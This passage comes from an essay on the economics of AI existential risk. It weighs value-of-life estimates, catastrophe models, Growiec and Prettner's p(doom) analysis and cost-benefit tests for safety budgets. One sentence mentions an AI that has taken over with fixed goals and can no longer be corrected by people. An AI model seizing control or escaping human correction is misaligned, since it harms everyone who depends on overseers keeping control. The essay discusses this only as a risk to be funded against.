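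Martin and Pindyck develop a more general model of catastrophes that kill. In their model, pandemics arrive at random, each killing some fraction of the population and leaving the survivors' consumption unchanged. They find that society would give up more than 10% of its consumption forever to eliminate the threat. The figure is this high partly because the model also includes the risk of severe economic slumps, and people who might become much poorer for other reasons are willing to pay more to prevent pandemics.

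They treat a death as equivalent to a drop in consumption, rather than adding a constant to utility, and use the VSL to set the size of the drop. They report that most VSL studies find values of 3 to 10 times lifetime consumption or income. Without discounting, that multiple of lifetime consumption equals the life-year ratio, and the range is close to the one that other evidence for the United States supports.

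Their earlier work shows why a society can't work out how much to pay to remove each threat separately and then add up the amounts. Suppose Bea faces two independent 10% risks. She would give up 37.5% of her consumption to remove either one, but only 53% to remove both, because after the first payment she has less to spare. A government that evaluated AI, pandemics and nuclear war one at a time could approve a larger total budget than its citizens would be willing to pay.

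Covid and most other pandemics leave survivors, so we can learn little from them about what people would pay to prevent extinction. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier 2025) looks at asteroid defence instead. The United States has spent perhaps $3 billion on finding and deflecting asteroids since 2015, including a 2022 mission that changed the path of a harmless one. Chevalier guesses that this has halved the risk of a devastating strike, which would reduce the probability of losing the US population over ten years by 12 in a million. Across 340 million people, that is about 4,100 lives saved, at a cost of roughly $750,000 each, or a tenth of the $7.5 million per life that Jones uses.

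The estimate is rough, as Chevalier says. Her probability includes asteroids large enough to destroy a city but not a country, and assumes that any that hit the United States would kill every American. Excluding these smaller asteroids raises the implied value to about $1.2 million, which is still low.

One possible explanation is that people consider extinction less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. Another is that they can't judge tiny probabilities. Indifference doesn't seem to be the problem, since 60% of American adults in a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites said asteroid monitoring should be a top priority for NASA. Countries also have a reason to let others pay, because a deflected asteroid protects everyone. Government budgets reflect all these factors, so they are better evidence of what a government is likely to spend than of how much people value their own lives, which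 the VSL measures better.

### Paying out of future riches

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner report much larger payments. With log utility, growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption forever to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They say that with curvature above 1, the planner would either refuse AI or give up almost everything.

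Their formula for log utility comes to

share given up = 1 − e^(−δ × (v + g/ρ)),

where g is growth with AI and ρ is the discount rate. Their figures imply a v of 10.8, and replacing it with 6 lowers the payment only to 80%. This result therefore depends much less on the zero point than their limits on acceptable risk do. Most of it comes from g/ρ, which is 10. Without growth, a ratio of 6 gives 45%, as in the earlier table. A curvature of 2 and a ratio of 6 give 88% with their growth and discount rates, so the payment would be large but some way short of everything.

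A payment of 80% is less severe than it sounds, because the planner gives up a share of an income that grows by 30% a year. People would be back at today's consumption in less than six years, and they would keep getting richer. The result shows how much future wealth people should be willing to trade for safety. It isn't an estimate of how much a government should spend before AI arrives, when the wealth doesn't yet exist and nobody is likely to lend against it.

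The economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell study how safety spending should change as a society grows richer. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, as Growiec and Prettner summarize it, the yearly risk of extinction is

m = constant × C^ε × x^β,

where C is consumption, x is the share of output that people consume, and ε and β are positive. Growth makes the world more dangerous, and withholding output from consumption to reduce the risk makes it safer. Humanity can avoid eventual extinction only if the share it consumes shrinks towards zero fast enough.

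Letting consumption fall to a tiny share of output isn't as grim as it sounds, because a tiny share of an enormous output can still be a lot. People with a curvature above 1 would also choose roughly this. With a curvature of 2, doubling consumption raises the life-year ratio from 6 to 13, and the ratio of safety spending to consumption would more than double if the risk and the effectiveness of spending stayed the same. Risk can then rise while people are fairly poor and fall once they are rich enough to pay for safety. Aschenbrenner and Trammell call this dangerous period a "time of perils" and suggest that faster growth might be good because it gets humanity through sooner.

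With log utility, doubling consumption raises the ratio only to 6.7, so the incentive to spend more on safety is much weaker. The argument also assumes that people become rich first and buy safety afterwards, which may not hold for AI. If the system that makes them rich might also kill them, they have to pay for safety out of today's income. Growiec and Prettner add that an AI that had taken over with fixed goals might not recognize a growing danger, and people could no longer correct it.

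### What the money could buy

Every spending result above depends on how much each dollar reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. Jones's figures for effectiveness are guesses, so he varies them widely. Even a high VSL wouldn't justify spending if nobody had useful ideas for reducing the risk. The formula also assumes that risk falls along one smooth curve from the first billion dollars to the first trillion. If a few neglected research projects could remove a lot of risk cheaply, some spending would be justified even where the formula gives zero.

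A break-even test doesn't need the formula. In slides from August 2025, Jones called it "straightforward to justify" spending $100 billion, which is a third of 1% of GDP, or about $294 per American. If a life is valued at $7.5 million, this spending is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by at least 1 in 25,000. With a VSL a quarter as large, it would have to lower the probability by four times as much. People who disagree about the total risk can still discuss whether a specific programme would pass this test.

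Another objection is that there are much cheaper ways to save lives. A comment on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the charities GiveWell recommends save a life for about $5,000, roughly 1/2,000 of the VSL. This is the right comparison for a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible. Since extinction would kill about 8 billion people, $1 billion of safety spending would have to lower its probability by 1 in 40,000 to save as many present lives as the charities would.

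The VSL measures what Americans would pay to protect themselves, and the US government uses it to decide on air quality and road safety without asking whether the money would save more lives in Malawi. Using the VSL to justify safety spending is therefore consistent with how the government makes other decisions. But a government that cared equally about everyone would have to use the donor's test, and a programme could pass the VSL test while failing the donor's by a wide margin. Counting future people would help safety spending pass the donor's test, although the charities also save people who will go on to have children. The charities also couldn't keep saving lives at $5,000 each if they received hundreds of billions of dollars.

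It is also unclear whether AI safety could use that much money. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones's modelling points to spending at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. If each safety researcher cost $500,000 a year, that would pay for about 620,000 of them. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that only about 400 people worldwide were working on AI alignment in 2022. Training hundreds of thousands more would take years, and many of the best candidates already work on making AI more capable. Some of the money could buy computing power instead, but most of it would have no obvious use at first.

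The economist Joshua Gans goes further, arguing in *I think we will be ok* that the only known way to deal with the risk is to slow AI down dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. If he is right about the method, the cost of safety is mostly lost income rather than research spending. Jones's model can include this cost because x is consumption given up for any reason, just as most of the cost of Covid was lost output. But the cost of a slowdown depends on how much growth people expect from AI and how much they would value the extra income, which is uncertain and depends on the curvature of utility.

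In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue for more spending on the grounds that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify large sums even if it gives future generations no weight. Cutting the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save 340,000 American lives on average, which is worth about $2.5 trillion at $7.5 million per life. The argument requires only that some programme could reduce the risk by that much for less than $2.5 trillion, so it doesn't depend on the total risk being high.

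Even a programme that passes a cost-benefit test may go unfunded. The United States would bear the full cost of its safety programme, but about 96% of the people protected would live elsewhere. Chevalier warns that other countries might respond by spending less on safety, or might speed up their AI development if the United States slowed its own. Jones tells Gilson that AI companies have a similar reason to keep racing, and suggests taxing the chips that AI runs on to fund safety research.

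Actual spending on AI safety is far smaller. *The Economics of p(doom)* uses an estimate of around $50 million for 2020, when companies were spending billions on making AI more capable. One percent of US GDP is about 6,000 times that estimate. Growiec and Prettner note that the number of safety researchers has surely grown since 2022, but so has the number working on capabilities. If safety spending had grown twentyfold since 2020, to $1 billion, one percent of GDP would still be about 300 times as much.

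The gap suggests that the next increase in spending is worth making, but it doesn't prove that the right budget is 1% of GDP. If the risk is 1%, the case for that budget depends on the inflated results. Another $1 billion would cost each American about $3. At $7.5 million per life, that would be worth spending if it lowered the probability of extinction by at least 1 in 2.5 million. At the bottom of Banzhaf's range for the VSL, the required reduction would be about 1 in 600,000.
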